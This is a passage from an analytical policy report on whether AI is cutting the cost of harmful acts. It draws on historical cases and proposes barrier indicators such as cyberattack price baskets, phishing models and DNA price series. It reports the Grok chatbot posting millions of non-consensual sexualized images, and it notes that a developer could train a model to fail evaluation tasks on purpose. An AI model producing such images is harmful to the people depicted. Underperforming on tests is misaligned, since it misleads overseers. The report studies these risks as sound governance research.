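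A government can also restrict access to a hosted model, which it could not do with a computer already sold abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that when a letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody could switch off a cluster in Beijing in this way, or an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

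### Missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest class, Category I, covers systems that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The founders chose 500 kg because they thought a simple nuclear warhead weighed about that much.

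Since the agreement began in 1987, small engines, satellite navigation and electronics have become cheap commercial goods. The Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that explodes when it hits its target, carries a warhead of about 50 kg and can fly well over 1,000 km. Estimates of its cost commonly range from $20,000 to $50,000.

The Shahed carries only a tenth of the Category I payload, so it falls outside the regime's strictest category, but the regime still covers it. Category II includes complete drones with a range of 300 km or more, even if they carry much less, according to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017). Members decide on those exports case by case, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs* from BIS, the US export control agency. Until October 2023, a UN resolution also required Iran to get the Security Council's approval before exporting anything on the regime's list. Britain,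 France and the United States argued that Iran had broken the resolution by sending Shaheds to Russia.

The regime failed to stop the Shahed mainly because it lacked authority over the countries making it. Iran is not a member. Russia is, but the agreement restricts exports, not domestic production, so it did not prevent Russia from building its own version. A limit on complete drones also does little to control their parts. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the investigators of Conflict Armament Research, examines the commercially available components in drones of this type.

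The claim fits smaller drones better. A quadcopter that carries a grenade 15 km falls outside both categories, and Russia and Ukraine use such drones in vast numbers.

Category I restrained sales of large, expensive drones, but mostly those made in the United States. China, Turkey and others sold drones to customers the United States had turned away, according to the Washington Institute (2025). Lewis writes in *H200* that Turkey built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell to it. The United States has since loosened its reading of the rules twice, first for drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour and then, in September 2025, to speed up drone sales more generally. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for going further because missiles and drones have become "widely available weapons of choice".

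Cheap drones have done great harm. Ukraine's air force counted 810 of them, including decoys, on one night in September 2025. Ten Shaheds carry as much explosive as one Category I missile and cost perhaps $350,000 in total. A defender that fires a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. *Ukraine war drives European demand for bigger, cheaper missile arsenals* (Rugamer, Kahn and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that European militaries are now looking for cheaper missiles and interceptors. Ukraine had already adapted by using cheap interceptor drones, but it had to adapt again when Russia responded with jet-powered weapons that outpaced them, as RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* describes.

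Category I may still have served its purpose of keeping nuclear-capable missiles scarce. A rule can prevent one harm while another grows below its threshold, much as an AI framework might prevent a biological attack but have no effect on fraud.

The comparison with AI is weaker on who causes the harm. Russia is a state at war, with factories and a clear intent to attack, so its use of cheap drones is little evidence of what lone offenders would do. A drone also works only once and leaves wreckage that investigators can trace to a supplier, whereas a copied model can run repeated attacks and may leave much less evidence.

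### The cost of following someone

For most of the twentieth century, the police did not have enough officers to follow everyone. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that privacy depends on such physical and technological barriers as well as on law. The expense of an activity can protect people from it much as a legal right would. Lawmakers may therefore never write that right into law, and they may not notice when a new technology removes this protection. Surden proposes replacing the lost barrier with a legal one, for example by requiring a warrant.

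US courts had based their rules on where the police watched, regardless of how much the surveillance cost. In the 1980s, the Supreme Court held that a person driving on public roads had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those movements.

Satellite tracking later made long surveillance cheap. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had no valid warrant to attach the device, and five of the nine justices also thought that such long tracking invaded the driver's privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that long surveillance had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014).

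| Method | Cost per hour, 1 day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The five-car figure assumes one agent in each car at $50 an hour, plus $5 an hour to run the car. A beeper sends a radio signal that agents can pick up from a few miles away, so two agents are enough, but they still have to drive after the suspect. With GPS, agents work only while they install and remove the device. Bankston and Soltani left out the price of equipment and the cost of reviewing the data.

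From these figures they proposed a rule. A new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if

cost with the old technique ÷ cost with the new technique ≥ 10.

Over 28 days, tracking someone with a beeper is only 2.6 times cheaper than using five cars, so it satisfies the rule. GPS tracking is about 295 times cheaper than using a beeper and fails by a wide margin. The rule explains why the Court accepted beepers on public roads in the 1980s but objected to GPS in 2012.

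This is a tripwire defined by cost, and it uses the same factor of ten as the threshold for high-impact cyberattacks that Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 and dropped seven months later. It shows that such a rule can be written and applied, at least where the costs are mostly wages. Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". The exact factor hardly matters for long surveillance, where a ratio of 295 would exceed almost any limit. But for short tracking, which Alito thought acceptable, it can decide the result. GPS is only about 11 times cheaper than a beeper for a single day, and if installing and removing either device took a total of three hours instead of two, the ratio would fall to about 8 and the police could go ahead.

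Another weakness of the rule is that its baseline moves. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so a series of devices that were each four times cheaper than the last would never reach the rule's threshold. They partly avoid this by treating GPS and phone tracking as one generation, but a judge must then decide where a generation begins. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) finds a similar fault in privacy law generally, arguing that the law ignores small intrusions and that people get used to being watched as these intrusions add up.

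In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records. It remarked on how cheap phone tracking had become but did not adopt a numerical test. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that using AI to analyse city camera footage should also count as a search. That technology lowers the cost of reviewing the data, a cost that Bankston and Soltani had set aside.

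Warrants restrain the police because the police answer to courts, but they don't protect an anonymous critic from a stalker who spends a few dollars using an AI agent to find out who the critic is. To limit misuse by private people, someone else, such as the developer that runs the model, would have to make these searches expensive again.

### Fake sexual images

In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Making each video took hundreds of pictures of the target, a good graphics card, hours of processing and some knowledge of machine learning. It was already possible to make such videos, but few people had the skill and patience to do it.

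Many laws against sharing intimate images without consent applied to real pictures, so a fake could fall outside them no matter how convincing it was or how many people could make one.

App developers then removed the need for skill. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude could turn one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about half a minute, and the full version cost $50. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies and imitations spread. The security firm Sensity found that by July 2020, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, most of them private individuals. In September 2023, 34 services for making fake nudes drew 24 million visitors, according to the research company Graphika.

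The largest known surge came around the start of 2026 on the social network X, where anyone could ask the chatbot Grok to alter a photograph that another user had posted. People asked it to undress women, and it posted the results in public replies for free. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. It had posted only about 300,000 images in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

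Both totals are extrapolations. The campaign group based its total on a sample of 20,000 images and did not examine the requests behind them, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. Even if the number of victims was a small fraction of the total, that would still be many people in less than two weeks.

Fake nudes had been possible for eight years, so a test of whether Grok could do something new and dangerous would have found nothing. The harm they cause is also far below the death tolls and financial losses in most developers' frameworks. For both reasons, they are the clearest case of the harm that the critics describe.

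But the last step was sudden. Use rose about fourteenfold within days because X had given a very large audience the tool with weak safeguards, and because the requests became a fad. An index of AI prices would not have shown this rise. X could also reverse much of the change. In January, it first let only paying subscribers request images in replies, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and British and European regulators opened investigations.

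The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such fakes. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request, so that duty took effect four months after the surge on X.

Harm from fake images is unusually easy to cause, so other AI harms may not follow the same course. The offender needs no laboratory, accomplice or way to turn the image into money. Many people are willing to make such an image out of spite or curiosity, and the victim can do almost nothing to prevent it.

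### Uranium enrichment and printed guns

Nuclear weapons show that a barrier can fall a long way without the expected result. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, which is scarce in natural uranium and has to be concentrated by a process called enrichment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the material itself, and treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Their count does not depend on how cheaply a state can enrich uranium.

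Uranium enrichment has become much cheaper. The older method, gaseous diffusion, uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of separation work, while a modern centrifuge uses about 50. Material for one weapon takes roughly 5,000 units. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $625,000 with gaseous diffusion and $12,500 with centrifuges. Electricity is only part of the expense. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide because they are smaller and draw less power.

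In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today.

People disagree about why. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) partly credits export controls on the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, and recommends similar controls on AI chips. The nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, so their restraint must owe more to politics than to controls. There is evidence for both views. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite the controls. Most other states with the necessary industry never seriously tried, even as centrifuges became cheaper, because they had signed a treaty,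 relied on an ally's weapons or feared the penalties.

The nuclear case offers only limited reassurance about AI. Diplomats can bargain with each of the world's fewer than 200 states, and inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to track copies of a downloaded model. The closest parallel is the use of AI to make a biological weapon, because the attacker still needs materials that a supplier can refuse to sell.

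Printed firearms at first look like another case of exaggerated fear. In May 2013, people downloaded the plans for the Liberator, a printable plastic pistol, about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department had them taken offline. No wave of killings with printed guns followed in the United States, where most people who wanted a gun could already get a better one more easily.

The conclusion changes if the category includes all homemade guns. US police recovered about 1,600 suspected homemade guns in 2017 and more than 27,000 in 2023, according to the federal firearms agency. Some of the rise reflects better reporting. But many of these guns came from kits of nearly finished parts, which took little skill to assemble and which people could, for years, often buy without a background check. The kits removed the main barrier for buyers who would have failed that check. The same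 technology can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which guns the analyst counts.

### What separates the cases

How many people already wanted to cause the harm, and whether they still lacked something scarce, mattered more than how far the cost fell. Electricity for uranium enrichment became about 50 times cheaper, but few states took advantage of it, while a much smaller saving in effort on X seems to have been enough to produce millions of fake images. People who wanted to make those images needed only an app. Countries that bought fast computers still needed test data to simulate a nuclear explosion, and states that wanted nuclear weapons still needed uranium and a willingness to face the consequences.

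How regulators counted also mattered. Computer export officials and the missile regime measured one machine or one missile at a time, so buyers could get round the limit by using many small ones. Nuclear inspectors add up all the material a country holds, so ten small stocks count the same as one large one. A capability threshold resembles the computer limits because it applies to one model at a time, regardless of how many people use that model or how often.

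Six cases cannot show how often falling costs lead to serious harm, especially when the cases are well known. Auditors and journalists write about controls that fail, but rarely about technologies that became cheap without incident. Suppose that 40 dangerous technologies each became ten times cheaper and four of them led to widespread harm, a rate of 10 percent. A writer looking for failed controls might find those four and only one of the other 36, and would put the rate at 80 percent. Relying on Cronin's examples, dynamite and the AK-47, could lead to a similar overestimate.

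A fairer test would choose technologies by how far their cost had fallen, before anyone looked at what followed. It would have to include DNA synthesis, which has become far cheaper without a known attack that depended on it. It would also have to define each technology in advance, so that nobody could decide after seeing the results whether to count printed guns as a false alarm and gun kits as a disaster, or to treat both as one technology.

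## Indicators that would track falling barriers

The fifth premise of the cost collapse argument is that someone could measure the fall in barriers early enough to act on it. That would require a barrier indicator, a repeated measure of how much money, time or skill a given harmful act takes. Export officials in the 1990s could at least look up the speed of an ordinary computer, but nobody publishes the price of breaking into a power company. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate such prices, mostly for hacking.

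### A price index for cyberattacks

Rodriguez and colleagues would use a four-stage method to estimate how much each AI model could change the cost of typical attacks. Their "basket of cyber goods" would track prices the way an inflation index does.

They begin by choosing the attacks. Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

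- *Phishing*, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- *Malware*, such as ransomware
- *Denial of service*, which floods a website with traffic until it fails
- *Man-in-the-middle attacks*, which intercept messages between two parties
- *SQL injection*, which slips commands to a database through a web form
- *Zero-day attacks*, which exploit flaws the software's maker does not know about
- *Cross-site scripting*, which plants malicious code in a web page

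The next stage is to find the expensive parts of an attack. Ten of Google's hacking experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. They assumed a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI, and gave a range of working days and expenses for each phase. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total.

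| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Final theft, spying or sabotage | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Remote control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

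These shares limit how much AI can save by improving one phase. If AI made preparing tools free and changed nothing else, an attack with average shares would cost 36 percent less. If reconnaissance were also free, the saving would be 55 percent. To cut the cost of an attack by 90 percent, AI would have to help with almost every phase.

In the third stage, evaluators build tests for the bottlenecks. The tests should measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The last stage combines the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more a model could cut costs.

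Rodriguez and colleagues tried part of this on an early model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the firm Pattern Labs. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40 percent success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6 percent. They concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale to attacks. The scores are now out of date, since models released in April 2026 have completed a simulated 32-step attack.

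The trial also measured ability, not cost. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of where AI might save money, but they gave no cost differential score and no AI-assisted cost to compare with the experts' estimates of the cost without AI. A model that solved a challenge for $5 would have received the same mark as one that needed $500. To produce a price index, an evaluator would have to record spending on every attempt, including failures, and repeat the same challenges with later models. Anthropic's smart contract study did something close to this by counting the tokens each successful attack used.

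### What an average hides

Any index has to combine several prices into one number. Suppose a basket contains three acts with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Over a year, the cost of the first falls to 10 percent of its old level, the second to 50 percent and the third to 90 percent. The usual weighted average gives

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 38.

A geometric average, which multiplies the prices instead of adding them, gives

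10^0.5 × 50^0.3 × 90^0.2 ≈ 25.

Someone who saw only the index would conclude that crime had become between 2.6 and 4 times cheaper, and would miss that one act had become ten times cheaper. A rule that called for action after a tenfold fall, like the cyber threshold that Google DeepMind dropped in 2025, would not trigger if it used the index.

The weights matter as much as the formula. If the act that became ten times cheaper had a weight of 20 percent and the one that hardly changed had 50 percent, the same three falls would give 62 or 49, depending on the formula.

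Consumer price indexes have this problem too, but it does less harm there because a household buys food, fuel and clothing and cares about the total, while a criminal can choose a single act. When several attacks serve the same purpose, such as stealing a company's data, the price of the cheapest one that works is more informative than the average. There is little reason to combine the prices of attacks that serve different purposes. The basket is still useful as a list of prices to check regularly.

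### A Bayesian network for phishing

A cheaper attack doesn't always lead to more harm, because defences change too. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose modelling attacks and defences together with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows. Each node has a few possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

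Their phishing example includes nodes for how well AI writes, how credible the email is, who the attacker is and how often filters catch the email. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A much simpler network shows the arithmetic. Suppose phishing emails are either personal or generic. Filters stop 60 percent of the personal ones and 90 percent of the generic ones. Of the emails that get through, employees click on 54 percent of the personal ones and 12 percent of the generic ones, the rates from the phishing experiment with 101 people. If a fifth of phishing emails are personal, then

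P(click) = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 5.3%.

Now suppose new evidence shows that cheap AI has raised the share of personal emails to 80 percent. The chance of a click rises to 17.5 percent. If filters then improve and stop 90 percent of personal emails too, the chance falls to 4.6 percent, slightly below where it started. An indicator based only on the attacker's costs would have shown the danger rising throughout.

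The calculation also works backwards. In the original situation, if an employee has clicked on a phishing email, there is an 82 percent chance that it was personal. Investigators could reason the same way to work out which change caused a rise in successful attacks.

Some of the probabilities have to come from experts, at least at first. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose experts put the click rate at 50 percent and are as confident as if they had seen 10 of 20 people click. If a real test then finds that 30 of 100 people click, the new estimate is (10 + 30) ÷ (20 + 100), or 33 percent. As more data come in, the original opinion matters less.

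Other evidence could come from model tests, the price of criminal AI services and records of past attacks. Jackson and colleagues cite the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, which counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. That comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so some of the rise must have other causes. A network needs an estimate of how much of the rise AI caused, which the count alone does not provide.

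Jackson and colleagues have built only small, illustrative networks. They found no standard way to turn a model's test score into a probability, the step that would connect the network to AI. They also warn that security companies, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats because they sell protection against them. Someone would have to keep adding new evidence and checking whether the network's arrows still make sense as attackers change their methods.

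A network can also make weak numbers look precise. The 54 percent click rate in the example came from a group of about 25 people. If the true rate were 30 percent, the estimate of 17.5 percent would fall to about 10 percent. Jackson and colleagues propose testing a network by giving it only the data from before a known incident, such as the extortion of 17 organizations, and checking whether it would have predicted something similar.

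A sample threshold adapted from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* shows how a network might handle gradual change. AI crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or if it causes a "rapid or dramatic" shift in the threat. A slow fall in the cost of phishing would therefore count only if defenders fell behind. That seems right for phishing, where filters can improve, but someone would have to measure defences as carefully as attacks.

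### Bottlenecks in biology and the price of DNA

Prices are a poor guide when something other than money holds an attacker back. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies report requested by the US Department of Defense and other agencies, assessed each synthetic biology capability on four factors: how usable the technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm.

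The committee also listed the bottlenecks that held each capability back and the developments that might remove them. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a later account of the framework, describes how analysts can use it to monitor advances that change what is possible. For the invoice fraud, analysts would identify the untraceable bank account as the bottleneck and watch for anyone who starts selling them. That could warn them before the number of frauds rises, which a price index for writing invoices could not do.

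The list is qualitative, so an analyst can tell when an advance has removed a bottleneck but has no scale for recording that a difficult step has become a third easier. This approach therefore suits sudden changes better than the gradual ones that concern the critics.

Biology does have one long-running data series. The biotechnology consultant Rob Carlson published curves for the cost of reading and writing DNA in 2003 and has updated them since, most recently in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025). But even a simple price series like this is hard to maintain. Useful data were already becoming harder to find by the time of Carlson (2014), *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*.

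The price of sequencing (reading) DNA has fallen much faster than the price of synthesis (writing it). According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, sequencing a human genome cost €2.5 billion in 2003 and now costs as little as €100 to €200. The price of synthesis has fallen only gradually over the last decade, to between €0.10 and €0.30 per letter. Someone who used sequencing prices as an indicator for biotechnology in general would have greatly overestimated how much easier it had become to make DNA.

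The price of DNA synthesis is also hard to interpret. Carlson noted on his blog, synthesis.cc (2022), that companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost to make. The price can therefore rise because investors want a profit, or fall because a new company wants customers, even when the technology hasn't changed.

The choice of unit can change how far the price of synthetic DNA seems to have fallen. *On DNA and Transistors* discusses a price of 34 cents per base pair, which the supplier GenScript reported for 2014. Because DNA has two strands, the same price is 17 cents per letter if each strand is counted separately. In August 2026, GenScript was advertising 15 cents per base pair, according to BioBricks' price-comparison page, *The research synthesis price index* (2026). The four suppliers on that page ranged from 7 to 15 cents. GenScript's price per base pair therefore more than halved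 in 12 years, but an analyst who mistakenly compared 15 cents with 17 cents would conclude that it had hardly moved.

The price of DNA could also fall for years without adding anyone to the actor pool, if other barriers still hold.

### What companies have promised to watch

Few AI companies have committed to monitoring anything like this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company tracks risks outside its own models and uses them to trigger safeguards. Examples include more frequent use of AI in successful cyberattacks, a change in who uses the model, and better software for getting results out of the model.

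Google DeepMind scored 50 percent on this criterion for considering information that doesn't come from testing the model, such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta scored 25 percent for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Neither of these is a commitment to measure what an attack costs. G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere each scored 10 percent, and the other six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored zero.

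The scores reflect what the companies have published, and some may do more in private. Stelling and colleagues give external indicators little weight. The criterion counts for a tenth of the marks for risk indicators, or about half a percent of a company's total grade.

### A short set of indicators

The proposals suggest a small set of indicators, with one for each main barrier and one for how quickly a capability spreads. The triggers below are illustrative.

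| Barrier | Measure | Source | Frequency | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars per success, for each of several fixed test attacks | Outside evaluator with a private test network, using the cheapest model that works | Every three months | Each threefold fall from the starting price |
| Time | Days from the release of a software fix to a working attack | The same evaluator, with a sample of new fixes | Every three months | Less time than half of users take to install the fix |
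| Skill | Percentage of beginners who complete a harmless substitute task, with and without AI | Randomized trial with an unchanging protocol | Every six months | AI at least doubles the success rate in two trials in a row |
| Availability | Months from a leading model's first success to an open model's | The same test attacks, with open models on a consumer graphics card | At each major open release | An open model completes half the steps of an attack |

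One indicator is the cost in dollars per success, including failed attempts and any human labour. It is compared with a fixed starting price, so small falls add up instead of being lost each time the baseline is reset. The evaluator can also check the result against what criminals charge for the same service. Meta already uses a similar comparison. Jackson and colleagues quote its scenarios for attacks and scams that AI could run for "significantly less than cost of services on black market".

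The availability measure estimates the adaptation window. The window's full length is known only after it has closed, when it is too late to prepare, so the trigger is partial success by an open model.

These indicators would work much better for hacking than for biology. Three of the four rely on tests that an evaluator can run on a computer, and only the skill trial covers laboratory work. None measures how many people want to cause harm, or whether some other barrier stops them.

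### Noise and lag

Chance alone can move an indicator as much as the change it is meant to detect. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The cost per success is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than three, which is as large as the money trigger. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of 1.4. At $1,000 each, 100 attempts would cost $100,000, far less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial with novices.

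The expert estimates for Google DeepMind's basket are even noisier. Including the 2020 SolarWinds spying campaign, one of 13 cases, raised the average cost of the final phase of an attack 32-fold, from $16,500 to $525,000.

False alarms and missed warnings are hardest to balance in the skill trial. Suppose 5 percent of beginners succeed with or without AI, and the trial has 75 people in each group. By chance alone, the AI group would do at least twice as well as the control group in about 23 percent of trials. Requiring the same result in a second trial cuts the rate of false alarms to about 5 percent. But if AI really did double the success rate, both trials would show at least a doubling only about 31 percent of the time, and confirmation would take another six months.

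The lag in detecting a fall in cost depends on how fast the cost is falling. At Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, the AI part of an attack becomes three times cheaper in about five months. At the 75-fold rate that Epoch found for the newest abilities, this takes about three months. Testing every three months would therefore catch most threefold falls soon after they happened, while with annual testing two or more could happen before the next test.

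It therefore looks feasible to measure the money needed for a hacking attack early enough to act on the findings. For biological attacks this looks doubtful, because laboratory trials take so long.

Crime counts lag more than any other indicator, because an attack enters the data only after it has happened and someone has noticed and reported it. They are still worth collecting as a check on the other indicators. If the cost of an attack falls tenfold and the number of attacks stays flat for two years, some other barrier is probably holding, and the cost indicator gave a false alarm about actual harm.

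### Gaming, secrecy and publication

A developer could make its model look less dangerous by training it to fail or refuse the particular tasks in the test. This is harder when the tasks are unpublished, as the 50 challenges in the Google DeepMind trial were. The money indicator is also harder to manipulate because it tracks the cheapest model that works, whoever made it. A company that made its own model fail would not change the reading if a rival's model could do the job for a similar price.

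Fixed tasks go out of date, however, because their details leak and software companies fix the flaws an attack relies on. Statisticians who track prices have the same problem when a product is no longer sold. They price the old product and its replacement in the same month and link the two series. An evaluator could link old and new test attacks in the same way.

Much of the best evidence is private. Rodriguez and colleagues used incident records from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and relied on Google staff for cost estimates, so an outsider could not repeat the work. Part of the basket reflects government-linked hackers whom Google had caught using Gemini. Attackers who used an open model or hid their activity better would be missing, and their methods may be the ones that most need watching.

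Criminals could also use the results to choose their attacks, for example if a public table showed that the cost of one kind had fallen from $5,000 to $500. The evaluator could instead publish how far the cost of each broad type of attack had fallen since tracking began, and share the model, method and target only with people who can fix the problem. A single average would reveal even less to criminals, but it would also hide the large falls that defenders need to know about.

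The risk of publishing an indicator depends on the harm it tracks. Fraudsters already see what criminal services cost, so a published figure adds little to what they know. But a detailed list of the obstacles a trained biologist would face in making a weapon, updated whenever one becomes easier to overcome, could help the few people who lack only that information. For biology, the evaluator might publish only whether an indicator had reached its trigger.

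### Whether a trigger is just another threshold

Each trigger in the table is itself a threshold. If an attack costs $1,000 at the start, a review begins when the price falls to $333, but not at $340. Jackson and colleagues criticize developers for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs instead of probabilities. But they also suggest that a company could sort their network's results into categories such as low, medium, high and intolerable, and the boundaries between those categories are cut-offs too. Some cut-off is hard to avoid, because a company has to decide whether to add a safeguard.

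Companies have already based thresholds on falling barriers. Jackson and colleagues report that the first draft of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled hackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. The AI company Magic's framework includes a threshold for a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Bankston and Soltani's test for police surveillance used the same factor of ten.

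Still, the proposed triggers differ from capability thresholds in two ways that matter to the critics. They depend on the cheapest way to carry out an act, so a price cut or a new open model can set one off even if no leading model has become more capable. The money trigger can also go off repeatedly. If the cost of an attack fell from $1,000 to $10, the trigger would go off at $333, $111, $37 and $12, whereas a single tenfold threshold would go off only at $100.

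Equal steps down in price can add very different amounts of danger. In the earlier example with 100,000 would-be attackers, the first tenfold fall in price let hardly any more of them afford the attack, while the fourth added tens of thousands. Ideally, the triggers would be closer together in the price range where many would-be attackers have similar budgets. Nobody knows where that range is, so spacing them equally is a guess, but the early triggers would at least prompt a review while few people can afford the attack.

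## Who can act when a barrier falls

A developer's own policy requires it to respond when its model crosses a capability threshold. When an indicator shows that a crime has become cheaper, it may be unclear who should respond. Suppose the AI for the invoice fraud costs $1,000 per success. A hobbyist publishes free software that halves the number of tokens the model uses, so the cost falls to $500. A cloud company then cuts its prices by 40 percent, and the cost falls to $300. The cost has fallen by more than two-thirds without anyone releasing a new model.

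The hobbyist and the cloud company both made lawful changes that mostly help honest users. No single decision caused the whole fall in the barrier. The same is true when AI companies each add a little risk, but here some of the contributors don't develop AI models.

### How models gain ability after release

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. They argue that these gains make it harder for a developer to find out, before release, what people will be able to do with its model.

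Inference gain comes from using more computation when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer. With one such technique, a very small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. A criminal who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore be able to make up some of the difference in performance by running an open model for longer.

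Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Building a system like this takes expertise, but anyone can copy a published design.

Asset gain requires something few people have, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have. Asset gain matters most for governments and does little to increase the number of actors who could cause harm.

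Goemans and colleagues argue that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can cause serious harm, even if the most dangerous abilities remain confined to the best models. This is close to the cost collapse argument. They are responding to the objection that the underlying model still limits what people can do, since most of the impressive demonstrations used leading models. They do not estimate how much any of these gains lowers the cost of an attack, and they call for research to measure it.

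### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers increasingly need to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A threshold based on that question would account for money and time as well as ability. But developers cannot anticipate every tool that other people will build, so Goemans and colleagues also consider four other places to intervene.

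- *Systems.* A company whose product makes a model much more capable, such as an advanced coding agent, could run its own safety tests. Regulators would first have to pick out the few such companies from a very large number.
- *Companies.* Rules for the whole organization could require a new review when, for example, it lets a model reason for much longer. They would not reach people who modify open models.
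- *Agents.* Identification codes and limits on access would make it easier to trace what an AI agent did and to restrict it.
- *Cloud providers.* Providers could verify customers' identities, scan for signs of misuse or look for unusual patterns of computing.

The cloud measures look most promising when combined. If a scan detected possible work on a pathogen just as a customer's computing use jumped, the provider might have grounds to inspect some of the records, unless the customer was verified and the work fitted its legitimate business. Privacy law, confidentiality and cost are serious obstacles. An attack may also use too little computing to be noticed. In Epoch AI's test, each successful attack on Firefox used about $1,000 of computing, which would hardly stand out among a large provider's customers.

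### The adaptation window

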